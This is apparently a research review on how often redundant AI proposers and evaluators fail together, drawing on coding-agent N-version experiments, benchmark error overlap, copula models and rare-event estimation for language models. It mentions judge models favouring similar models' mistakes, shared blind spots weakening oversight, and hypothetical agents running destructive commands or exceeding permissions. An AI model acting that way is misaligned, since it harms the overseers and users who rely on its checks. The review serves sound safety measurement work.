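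Bishop also calls the missile task "something of a 'worst case'" because of how easily it can mask mistakes. Any one set of radar points can satisfy one of its conditions, so one set can mask a mistake about another, as in his example of programs that output "yes" if any condition holds. He estimates that this masking could produce dependence ratios of ten to a hundred. The rejection of independence stands, but the task may account for much of the overlap.

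### The same task given to coding agents

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents, language models equipped with software for writing, running and correcting code. The experimenters combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages (Python, Rust and Pascal) into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program. They kept the 200-test threshold and the million inputs.

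Forty-eight programs passed the acceptance tests. Of the other configurations, twelve delivered no program, five delivered one that crashed immediately, and four delivered one that gave wrong answers. Shape of Code notes that the rejected programs got no opportunity for repair.

On the million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently (z = 29.2). Separate counts for the Python, Rust and Pascal programs each came to 419.

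The main cause was a geometric shortcut in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Three of the fifteen conditions depend on this test, and the shortcut caused failures in two of them. The correct test compares the given radius with that of the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many programs instead used the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an obtuse angle. In that case, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is larger.

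The smallest circle that contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has radius 5, while their circumcircle has radius 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle will report that they do not. Obtuse triangles are common, yet this mistake caused only a few hundred failures in a million inputs, probably in part because of the masking that Bishop described.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* attributes most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle test seems difficult rather than ambiguous. The specification requires checking whether the points can be contained within or on a circle, which leaves little room for another reading. A smaller group of failures did involve real ambiguity. Some programs measured an angle differently from the reference program, and at six significant digits the two methods gave different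 results in borderline cases, so whether those programs were wrong is partly a matter of convention.

In 121 pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The programs were in different languages in 81 of these pairs and came from different agent systems in 87. Using different agent systems made identical failures only slightly less common. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 55% of those from different systems had identical failures, compared with 65% of those from the same system. OpenAI's Codex was an exception, since none of its eleven admitted programs failed on any input. The acceptance results could not have shown which programs were better, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 tests.

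### What redundancy still gains

Redundancy can help even when failures are correlated. The experimenters formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and had each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the maximum number fell from 10,469 to 419. Of the groups, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

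The published counts make it possible to work out where this gain came from. They fit an arrangement in which 18 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, and one further pair shares ten failures of its own. A triple then fails on the 419 inputs whenever at least two of its members belong to the 18. This arrangement reproduces both the reported average and the exact number of triples without failures, and it divides the failures as follows:

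| Average failures per million inputs | Single program | Voting triple |
|---|---|---|
| On the 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| On all other inputs | 230 | Less than 1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed nearly all the failures that programs did not share, but only about a sixth of the shared ones. Most of the unshared failures came from a single bad program. In about 31% of triples, voting removed none of the 419 shared failures. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average triple would have failed on about 0.3 inputs per million.

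A proposer-evaluator design could do better than a vote, because the evaluator needs only one correct proposal. Only 816 triples (5%) consist entirely of programs from the 18. In nearly all the others, at least one program was right on every input, so an evaluator that could recognise the right output would have avoided the failure. But it would have to choose one program's output over that of the other two, and an evaluator with the same misconception about circles would choose the wrong one.

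The improvement from redundancy varies widely between experiments. In Knight and Leveson's data, the average triple of programs failed about 19 times less often than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, it would have failed more than 600 times less often. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) uses these data to examine Les Hatton's argument that three ordinary programs are better value than one excellent program, even when their failures are correlated. His argument assumes that redundancy reduces failures by a larger factor as the individual programs improve.

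To imitate better development, Littlewood and colleagues removed the least reliable programs one by one. The factor fluctuated between 7 and 92 but generally rose, as Hatton expected. The NASA programs showed roughly the opposite trend. Across six conditions with different numbers of failed sensors, the factor ranged from 2 to 64 and was lowest where the individual programs were most reliable. Neither experiment was designed to test how the factor changes with reliability, and the preliminary modelling by Littlewood and colleagues allowed for both trends. A designer who measures the benefit of three proposers today therefore can't assume that the next, more reliable generation will benefit as much.

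### Overlap across many tasks

The missile program is a single task, and a single misconception dominated the results when the experiment was repeated in 2026. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve language models attempted each problem five times for every combination of five programming languages and three prompt styles. The researchers dropped the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 21 edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

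Nogueira and colleagues measured dependence separately for each pair of programs. If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests independently, the expected number of joint failures is Eᵢⱼ = FᵢFⱼ/T. Z is the observed number of joint failures minus Eᵢⱼ, divided by the standard deviation of that difference under independence. On ordinary tests, Z averaged 2.04, and 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, the average rose to 3.39 and the share of pairs to 72%.

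The paper interprets this rise as evidence that failures align more closely under difficult conditions, but part of the rise occurs because Z depends on the number of tests. Z equals the phi correlation multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, so its maximum is 3 on ten tests and about 4.5 on 21. Converted to phi, the averages are roughly 0.68 for ordinary tests and 0.76 for edge cases. The overlap on edge cases still looks stronger, but by much less than the change in Z suggests.

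Using different models helped most. Majority votes among programs from different models achieved 44% of the reliability improvement that independent failures would have produced. Votes among programs from a single model achieved 27% with three programs and 24% with five. Using different programming languages helped slightly, and using different prompts hardly helped at all, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. No combination did better than the best model alone. The strongest pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

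These figures describe frequent failures, on problems that Nogueira and colleagues selected for being neither too easy nor too hard, by models that did not include the largest available. Their manual inspection of about 650 faulty programs also produced a finding relevant to rarer failures. On one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most contained the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the dimensions of a grid, and ignoring how the grid's contents were arranged. Two proposers that fail on different tasks may likewise share an underlying mistake that will make both fail on some task outside the test set.

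### From programs to plans

These experiments come closer than most evidence to the case of unobserved failures. At the end of the acceptance tests in 2026, 48 programs had perfect records, and the experimenters had no data on how their failures overlapped. Tests on the million inputs then revealed a fault that more than a third of the programs shared. The experimenters could discover this because every input had one correct output, a machine could check it, and the inputs came from a known domain. Novel, high-stakes plans have no known domain of inputs, and they usually meet the other two conditions only in part.

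A request to migrate a hospital's database has many acceptable answers, so there is no reference plan to compare a proposal with. Nogueira and colleagues excluded six problems from their study because several outputs would have been valid. Testers can still count joint failures to meet a definite requirement, such as making a backup first. But without a reference plan, they can't detect every failure by comparison, including the kinds they had not thought of. In the missile experiments, comparison with the reference program exposed the circumcircle mistake even though no one had written a test for it.

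A machine can check the parts of a plan that a simulator or a set of formal rules covers. It may not be clear whether the whole plan is sound until someone has carried it out, which is too late for a high-stakes plan. Human reviewers can judge some proposals beforehand, but not a million, and they may overlook the same things as the proposers.

The known input domain is the hardest feature of these experiments to replace. Knight and Leveson drew their inputs from a profile that staff at Boeing considered realistic, and they could argue that a million such inputs corresponded to about twenty years of operation. Nobody can draw a random sample from tasks that are new by definition, so there is no agreed distribution for defining individual or joint failure rates. A generator of plausible tasks would supply one, but it would cover only the situations its designers had imagined.

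It is also unclear whether overlap would be higher or lower for plans. Nogueira and colleagues regard contest problems as a best case for independence because the problems are self-contained and precisely specified, which implies that vaguer tasks should produce more shared failures. But Bishop's point about masking suggests that the missile task exaggerates overlap, and open-ended planning also gives proposers more ways to differ. Neither argument has been tested on plans, so the improvement factors of 3, 4, 13 and 19 that triples achieved in the experiments can't serve as estimates for a set of plan proposers.

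The method does apply to narrower questions. A developer could generate 100,000 variations of a database migration in a simulator, have both proposers plan each one, and automatically check whether both plans omit the backup or both exceed their permissions. This would measure how often the proposers fail together on those two requirements for that kind of migration.

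## Errors that language models share on benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Benchmarks offer a much broader record of failures than one missile program. Hundreds of language models have answered the same questions, and some public leaderboards publish every model's answer to every question, so anyone can count the questions that two models both got wrong. The counts are large because these errors are common, but the results are hard to apply to other kinds of failure.

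### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses data from Hugging Face's leaderboard (349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions) and Stanford's Helm leaderboard (71 models and 14,042 questions). When two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On Helm the figures were 60% and 33%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random choice would imply.

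Random choice is a low baseline, though, because if one wrong option looks plausible and the others look absurd, two unrelated models will both tend to pick the plausible one. This effect can't explain the most extreme pairs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Those questions made up about 22% of the benchmark. A designer who paired these models because they came from different companies might have ended up with two nearly identical models.

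The researchers also estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with higher agreement. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on shared errors was about 13.5 points higher on Helm, regardless of developer, and 5 points higher on Hugging Face.

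A simulation of hiring in the same paper comes closer to measuring an all-fail rate. Twenty firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Shared error accounts for only part of that gap, because some applicants may have been weak and some firms will have picked the same model.

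### What happens as models improve

Accurate models agree more often simply because both are usually right. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and err independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this. They began with an existing measure called error consistency,

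k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. For two models with the same failure rate, k equals the phi correlation. Their own measure, CAPA, keeps the formula but changes what counts as agreement. It uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the answer options. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products, which gives the chance that they would pick the same option. Two different wrong answers therefore count as disagreement. Chance agreement assumes that each model gives the correct option its average probability and spreads the rest evenly over the others.

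Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks and within individual subjects. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty explains little of the trend.

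Models can become more similar and still fail together less often. If two models have the same failure rate p, and φ is the correlation between their failures, their joint failure rate is p² + φp(1 − p). Suppose p falls from 50% to 20% while φ rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The joint failure rate then falls from 30% to 12%, but the second model still fails on 60% of the tasks that the first one fails. If the failures were independent, that share would fall from 50% to 20%.

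Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models, without giving the judges an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (the partial correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). An evaluator that resembles one of the proposers may therefore favour that proposer's mistakes.

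### Predicting the all-fail rate from pairs

These measurements all compare pairs of models, and pairwise overlap does not determine how often a whole set fails together. Chen counted such failures directly, using 67 models from 21 developers and 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%). To test whether this is more than the pairwise overlap would suggest, Chen needed a way to predict the rate for all 67 models from the correlations between pairs.

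The method starts from the *tetrachoric correlation*, which assumes that each model has a hidden score on every task, that these scores follow a bell curve, and that the model fails whenever its score is below a threshold. The model's failure rate determines the threshold. The tetrachoric correlation between two models is the correlation between their hidden scores that reproduces their joint failure rate. For example, if two models each fail on half of all tasks and fail together on 37.5%, phi is 0.5 but the tetrachoric correlation is 0.71.

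A *copula* is a rule for combining separate probability distributions into a joint one. The Gaussian copula treats the models' hidden scores as coming from a single multidimensional bell curve. Once the correlations are known, it gives a probability for every combination of successes and failures, including failure by every model. In the simplest version, each model's hidden score is the sum of a factor common to all the models and a part specific to that model. The common factor can be thought of as how easy the task is, and once it is fixed, the models fail independently. This version is Eckhardt and Lee's theory with a difficulty function of a particular shape.

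The average tetrachoric correlation among Chen's models was 0.78, from which the single-factor version predicts that they all fail together on 2.1% of problems. A version that gives every pair its own correlation predicts 2.3%. The observed rate was more than twice either prediction. Putting the average phi of 0.53 into the formula instead of the tetrachoric correlation yields a prediction of 0.16% and an apparent 32-fold excess, a mistake Chen admits making in an earlier version.

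The Gaussian copula also contains an assumption about rare failures. The next table keeps the tetrachoric correlation at 0.71 and varies only how often each of two models fails:

| Failure rate of each model | Share of A's failures on which B also fails |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 75% |
| 1 in 100 | 27% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4% |

Fitting this copula to common errors and then applying it to rare ones assumes that the shared portion of failures shrinks towards zero as failures become rarer. That assumption can't be tested on the common errors. Under a common-shock model, the shared portion would stay high however rare the failures became. Chen also tried the Clayton copula, which allows extreme scores to remain linked. It predicted an all-fail rate of 2.6%, still only half the observed rate.

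Collecting more data doesn't correct a wrong choice of copula. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a simulation of three components whose individual and pairwise rates matched a Gaussian copula. The copula implied that all three would succeed together 39% of the time, but they did so only 33% of the time, and so they all failed together six percentage points more often than it implied. The simulation used the fitted copula to calculate a lower bound on success that should have held 95% of the time. The bound held in 36% of runs with 250 tests and in 1% of runs with 2,000, because the larger samples only made the estimate more precise around the wrong value.

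### How much seventeen problems can support

The 95% interval for Chen's all-fail rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The observed rate is 2.5 times the predicted rate, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4 that also allows for uncertainty in the prediction. Chance in the selection of problems is therefore unlikely to explain the whole excess.

Marking errors could explain some of the excess. If the answer key is wrong, or the marking program does not recognise a correct answer in an unusual form, every model that solves the problem appears to fail. If this had happened on ten of the 17 problems, the remaining seven would make up 2.1% of the total, the same as the original prediction. But removing those ten problems would also lower the prediction somewhat, so part of the excess might remain. Chen had already replaced a marking program that misread long answers.

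Chen guarded against this problem in a set of 63 programming tasks by including only tasks whose accepted solution passed the marking program. All eighteen models tested failed on the same five tasks (7.9%), which is 3.1 times the single-factor prediction (90% interval 1.5 to 6.2). On a harder set of 298 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 13. The result has the same direction on all three sets, though two of them contain the same kind of mathematics, and its size remains uncertain.

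The excess also grew with the number of models. In random groups that Chen drew from the 67, the ratio of observed to predicted all-fail rates rose from 1.0 for pairs to 2.5 for the full set. The ratio for pairs had to be 1 because Chen fitted the copula to pairs. Every smaller group also failed the 17 problems that all 67 models failed, so the observed rate could not fall below 5.2%, while the predicted rate kept falling as groups got larger. The growth therefore comes from the same 17 problems and is not separate evidence. It does suggest that a prediction from pairs will be less misleading for three proposers than for sixty.

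The counts below, worked out from Chen's published rates, show how many of the best model's failures another model could have prevented:

| | Mathematics | Programming | Science (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 67 | 18 | 52 |
| Questions | 330 | 63 | 130 |
| Best model wrong | 54 | 11 | 20 |
| All models wrong | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| Average phi between pairs | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

If an evaluator could always recognise a correct answer, adding the other models would have corrected about two thirds of the best model's failures in mathematics, just over half in programming and all of them in science. Average phi is nearly the same for programming and science, so it does not show the difference between them.

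### The effect of the answer format

Every science question was answered correctly by at least one model, in large part because the questions were multiple choice. A model that guesses at random among four options has a one in four chance of being right. If 52 models guessed independently, they would all be wrong on only about one question in three million. These lucky guesses help an evaluator only if it already has the correct answer.

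In Chen's free-response version, the count of ten all-fail questions out of 79 depends on the marking rule. No simple program could mark these answers, so five language models marked them by majority vote, and none marked its own. The count falls to three (3.8%) if one judge's approval is enough and rises to 19 (24%) if all five must approve an answer. The judges might also share blind spots with the models they were marking, so even the strictest count could be too low.

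Fifty-two models answered the multiple-choice questions and eighteen answered the free-response ones. A larger set is more likely to include a correct answer. But the questions were also harder without options, since eleven models that answered both versions averaged 66% accuracy with options and 51% without. Another 51 questions were excluded because at least one model gave no usable answer. The models that answered these questions did poorly, so the true free-response rate is probably higher.

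A request for a plan resembles a free-response question because it doesn't come with a list of options that includes a sound plan. All-fail rates from multiple-choice benchmarks therefore probably understate how often a set of AI proposers would all fail on the same request.

### Changing the model and changing the developer

A designer who has two copies of one model can replace one with a different model from the same developer or from another developer. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared these choices in an experiment whose main hypotheses they registered in advance. Agents carried out retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy, and a program checked the results. The first agent always used Mistral Small, and the second used Mistral Small, a smaller Mistral model, or Google's Gemma 3. Each combination attempted 6,000 tasks.

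Two agents that both ran Mistral Small failed on 39% and 37% of tasks. They failed together on 36%, compared with the 15% expected if their failures were independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the combinations using the *odds ratio*, which is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. Replacing the second copy of Mistral Small with Gemma made the odds ratio about seven times lower. Replacing it with the smaller Mistral model lowered the ratio by nearly as much, and the difference between the two replacements was within the margin of error.

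The joint failure rate fell only from 36% to 33%, despite the sevenfold reduction. When A failed, a copy of A also failed 92% of the time, and Gemma also failed 87% of the time.

In the main experiment, the second agent also received the first agent's output, so the two were not proposers in the sense used here. In a supplementary test where Grok 4.5 went first, Mistral Small failed as the second agent on only 6% of tasks. This suggests that its failures in the main experiment were often caused by the output it received, though the mix of tasks may also have differed. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested two arrangements in which the agents worked separately. Replacing a copy of the same model with a different model again reduced the overlap in failures, and whether the replacement came from another developer made no consistent difference.

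The experiment tested only one model for each alternative, and all three were small models that failed on 37% to 51% of tasks, so it can't show that the choice of developer never matters. But other measurements also suggest that it matters little. Chen found an average phi of 0.80 between repeated runs of one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. The difference between same-family and different-family pairs was much smaller, with phi at 0.53 and 0.46 respectively on a mixed set of benchmarks and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder one. Most of the measured reduction in phi came from using a second model at all, and choosing one from a different company added little.

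### Forecasts of events that nobody could predict

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports some of the highest error correlations between models from different developers. GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs, and 0.78 after Spiro excluded questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

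Some of that correlation would exist even between perfect forecasters. Suppose three forecasters correctly give a 70% probability to each of many events. Each forecaster has an error of −0.3 when an event happens and 0.7 when it does not. Their errors correlate perfectly, although no forecaster made an avoidable mistake.

The published accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The Metaculus community's forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the three models. Subtracting the part due to each model's general tendency to say yes too often leaves an error variance of about 0.16. If the community's forecasts were as good as anyone's could have been, unpredictable outcomes would contribute 0.084 to the variance of every model's errors, which alone would produce a correlation of about 0.52. For the correlation to reach 0.77, the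 avoidable parts of the models' errors would also have to correlate at about 0.5.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. The community was not a perfect forecaster, so some of its error was avoidable, but it may also have had more recent information than the models. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors reportedly correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that figure comes from other questions, on which luck may have played a smaller part. Only the avoidable half matters in choosing proposers, because no choice of models can remove the part due to luck.

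### Do common errors predict other errors?

The comparisons so far give mixed evidence on whether overlap in one kind of error predicts overlap in another. Goel and colleagues found a similar trend across subjects and only a small effect of difficulty. But in Chen's tests, the answer format greatly affected the all-fail rate.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested more directly whether evidence from one setting predicts overlap in another. They collected about 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how different two models' responses were by compressing them, because texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. To exclude similarities that came only from using the same characters equally often, they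 repeated the measurement with the characters scrambled and kept only the differences that depended on character order.

They compared these differences with the models' shared errors on ten separate benchmarks, counting how often two models gave the same wrong answer. To account for plausible wrong options, they based the rate expected by chance on how often the other models chose each wrong answer. Model pairs shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks when their responses differed more. The average rank correlation between response difference and shared errors was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average excess of shared errors over chance was 0.167 for the least different pairs and 0.086 for the most different.

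The carry-over is weak, because a correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation that accuracy and similarity of meaning leave unexplained. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. Tieman and Markou's result also only ranks pairs by overlap and doesn't give the joint failure rate that a designer needs.

A *backtest* would check whether such a rate can be predicted. The experimenters would first record which proposers failed on which tasks and label each failure by type, such as miscalculating a total, ignoring a stated limit or acting outside the authorised scope. They would then withhold every task that tests one type and use the remaining types to estimate how much the proposers' failures overlap. They would predict the joint failure rates and the all-fail rate on the withheld type, and publish the prediction before counting the actual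 failures. After repeating this for every type, they could see how often the true rate exceeded the predicted bound.

This test has two versions. In the easier one, the experimenters know each proposer's failure rate on the withheld type and predict only how often the proposers fail together. This corresponds to a known type of failure whose joint rate is too low to measure. In the harder version, they know nothing about the withheld type, as with an unobserved failure, and must predict the individual rates too. Either prediction should also be more accurate than each of two simple assumptions: that failures are independent, and that the proposer with the lowest failure rate never fails alone.

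The prediction depends heavily on which measure of overlap the experimenters carry over. The supplementary test by Bhardwaj and colleagues is an example, although it changed the model and not the type of failure. Their published rates imply that Grok 4.5 failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks, and that the second agent, Mistral Small, failed on all 33 and on 80 others. Carrying over the overlap between Mistral Small and Gemma from the main experiment would have predicted about 5 joint failures using the dependence ratio, about 28 using the odds ratio, and 50 using phi, which is more failures than Grok had. The odds ratio came closest to the actual 33, but that may be a coincidence, because in a handoff one agent's bad output can cause the next one's failure.

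Among these studies, Tieman and Markou's comes closest to a backtest, because their measure of difference used no benchmark answers. But they looked for a correlation across benchmarks and did not predict the rate of a withheld type of failure. The leaderboard records behind *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* could be used for a first attempt at such a prediction, treating each subject as a type of failure. It would be more useful to hold back the questions that few models get wrong, fit the overlap on the rest, and check whether the shared portion of failures shrinks in the way the Gaussian copula implies.

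Even a successful backtest would provide limited evidence, because its sample size is the number of failure types, not the number of tasks. A method that gave valid bounds for all ten types in a record could still fail for up to 26% of similar types, at 95% confidence. The record also includes only types that somebody has already noticed and named, and that are frequent enough for experimenters to count the joint failures. If failures go unnoticed partly because all models and testers share a blind spot, models will fail together more often on the missing types than on the recorded ones, and the backtest will make the method look better than it is.

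## Estimating the probability of known but rare failures

Testers can estimate the probability of a failure that is too rare to turn up in ordinary testing, provided they can say in advance what it would look like. They steer the model towards the failure and then correct the estimate for the steering. Physicists and engineers have long estimated small probabilities this way, and since 2024 several groups have adapted their methods to language models.

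A failure can be rare because the model fails almost every time on a particular task, but the task seldom comes up. The tester then has to find the few tasks where the difficulty function is high. A failure can also be rare because the model fails on an ordinary task only in an occasional run, since a language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to a list of probabilities. The tester then has to measure a very small value of the difficulty function on one task.

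In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often a small model, given random inputs and always choosing its most probable next token, would output a particular token that few inputs produce. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues estimated how often a model shows a behaviour when asked each query in a test set repeatedly. They then used extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to forecast how the risk grows over the far larger number of queries that a deployed model receives. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by measuring a few prompts precisely and extrapolating from them.

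### Making the failure common

Suppose a model answers a certain request with a destructive command once in a million runs. Direct sampling would take about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing the command even once. In *importance sampling*, the tester alters the model so that the failure becomes common, runs the altered model, and gives each failure a weight that undoes the alteration. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model produces output y, and q(y) the probability that the altered one does. The estimate from N runs is

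μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(yᵢ) Φ(yᵢ), where w(y) = p(y)/q(y),

and Φ(y) is 1 if output y is a failure and 0 otherwise. If the alteration makes every destructive answer 500,000 times as likely, half of all runs fail and each failure has a weight of 2 in a million. In 100 runs about 50 fail, and the estimate is 50 × 0.000002 / 100, or one in a million.

The estimate is right on average if the altered model can still produce every failing output the original can. But a single estimate may be far off if the alteration raises the probability of some failures much more than others. Suppose the model can issue the command through a script or a database console, each accounting for half the total probability of failure, and the alteration makes only the script common. A sample of 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain no console failures, so the estimate will be half the true value. The tester will see no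 sign of this, because all the observed weights are equal. In the very rare sample that includes a console failure, its weight of 1 raises the estimate to about one in 1,000.

Long outputs make this harder to control. The weight of an output is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so a 10% discrepancy at each of 50 tokens compounds to a factor of 117.

Dorman and colleagues steered the outputs without altering the model. They used TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and asked how often it writes text that is very hard to read. Their program cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours harder text. The program strengthens this preference step by step. They then combined the samples, using a statistical method from computational chemistry, to estimate the probability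 for the unsteered model. With about 400 million generated tokens, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could with the same number.

The extreme stories were mostly repetition, with one syllable recurring dozens of times, but the model gave them high probability. Nobody knows the true probabilities of stories this extreme, so Dorman and colleagues checked how much their estimates changed when they doubled the number of steps. Some of the most extreme estimates changed by nearly their whole value, and they consider those correct only to an order of magnitude.

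Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, chose failures whose true probability they could establish by another method. In most of their tests, the "failure" was the appearance of one particular token anywhere in an output of up to 50 tokens. The model outputs a probability for that token at every step, and from these probabilities they could calculate reference values accurate to about 1%, even for events with a probability of one in a billion.

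Their method trains the model towards the failure. One part of the training objective, the *surrogate*, rewards progress towards it, for example by raising the probability of the target token at each step. Another part penalises departures from the original model's token probabilities, to keep the altered model from failing in only a few artificial ways. A feedback rule strengthens the penalty when the observed weights become too uneven.

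Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a Gemma-2 model (2.6 billion). For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 128 runs of the altered model typically gave an estimate within a factor of 15 of the truth in 95% of repetitions. For 50-token outputs and events rarer than one in 10 million, getting within a factor of ten took about 1,100 runs, compared with 92 million by direct sampling. Training the altered model took another 38,400 runs per event, but even with training included, the method used about 950 times less compute than direct sampling.

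The method's advantage over direct sampling shrank when the failure had several parts. When three given tokens all had to appear, in any order, direct sampling was more efficient for four of the five combinations tested, while the method was eleven times more efficient for the rarest. An agent that obtains permissions and then deletes a database is more like these combinations than like a single token. Yang and colleagues suggest using the delete command alone as the surrogate here, since the full failure cannot happen without it.

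### Reaching the failure in stages

*Splitting* avoids weights between two models. The tester needs a score s that rises as an output or input gets closer to failure, with failure at some threshold τ, and sets intermediate levels L₁, L₂ and so on below it. The probability of failure is then a product:

P(s ≥ τ) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ τ | s ≥ L_K).

A tester can estimate a one-in-a-million probability without observing anything rarer than one in ten, by multiplying the probabilities of six stages that each succeed one time in ten. The tester might start with 1,000 random samples, keep the 100 with the highest scores, and copy these until there are 1,000 again. A program then varies the copies at random, keeping every score at or above the level already reached, and the next stage begins.

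Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem. The target tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, in models of one, two and four layers. Text is hard to vary in small steps, so they varied the model's *activations*, the internal numbers from which it computes the next token. They scored each set of activations by the margin by which the target token beat all others.

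They compared this with three of Wu and Hilton's methods. Two were importance samplers, which search for inputs that produce the target token. For the rarest targets, they often found none and returned an estimate of zero. The third, quadratic logit decomposition, divides the activations from each of n inputs into two components and recombines these into n² artificial activations, as if the components were independent. It never returned zero, but it overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest targets. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more across targets.

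The best method depends on how much overestimates and underestimates each matter. When Parulekar and Liu penalised the two about equally, splitting performed best for the one- and four-layer models and tied for best for the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the method that overestimates performed best. A designer who wants an upper bound on a failure rate also has reason to prefer a method that overestimates, if it does so reliably.

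Even the reference values are uncertain for events this rare. They come from 4.3 billion random inputs, so an event with a probability of one in a billion occurred only about four times, and the standard error is nearly half the estimated probability. Parulekar and Liu regard their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not guarantees.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of failure by copying and dropping outputs while the model is still writing them. Many outputs start at once, with equal weights that add up to 1. At each checkpoint, a program groups the unfinished outputs by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies some and drops others so that every group has about the same number, and adjusts the weights to keep each group's total unchanged. The estimate is the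 sum of the weights of the outputs that fail. It is right on average however the outputs are grouped, but poor grouping makes it vary more.

They tested this on a 33-million-parameter TinyStories model, with toxic stories as the failure. Direct sampling of about a million stories gave a reference of 1.24 in 100,000 for one prompt. The methods below each had 14,336 samples per estimate. The first row is calculated from the reference, and the others come from 40 repetitions:

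| Method | Mean estimate (per 100,000) | Standard deviation (per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity score | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped first by activations, then by score | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| LMTailRisk | 1.7 | 3.7 |

The best version's estimates averaged within 4% of the reference, but a single estimate was typically off by more than the probability it was estimating. The estimates varied as much as those from direct sampling with about twice as many samples. The average was close to the reference partly by luck, since the reference is based on only about 13 toxic stories. Grouping by the toxicity score alone did worse than direct sampling, presumably because the opening words of a story reveal little about how it will end.
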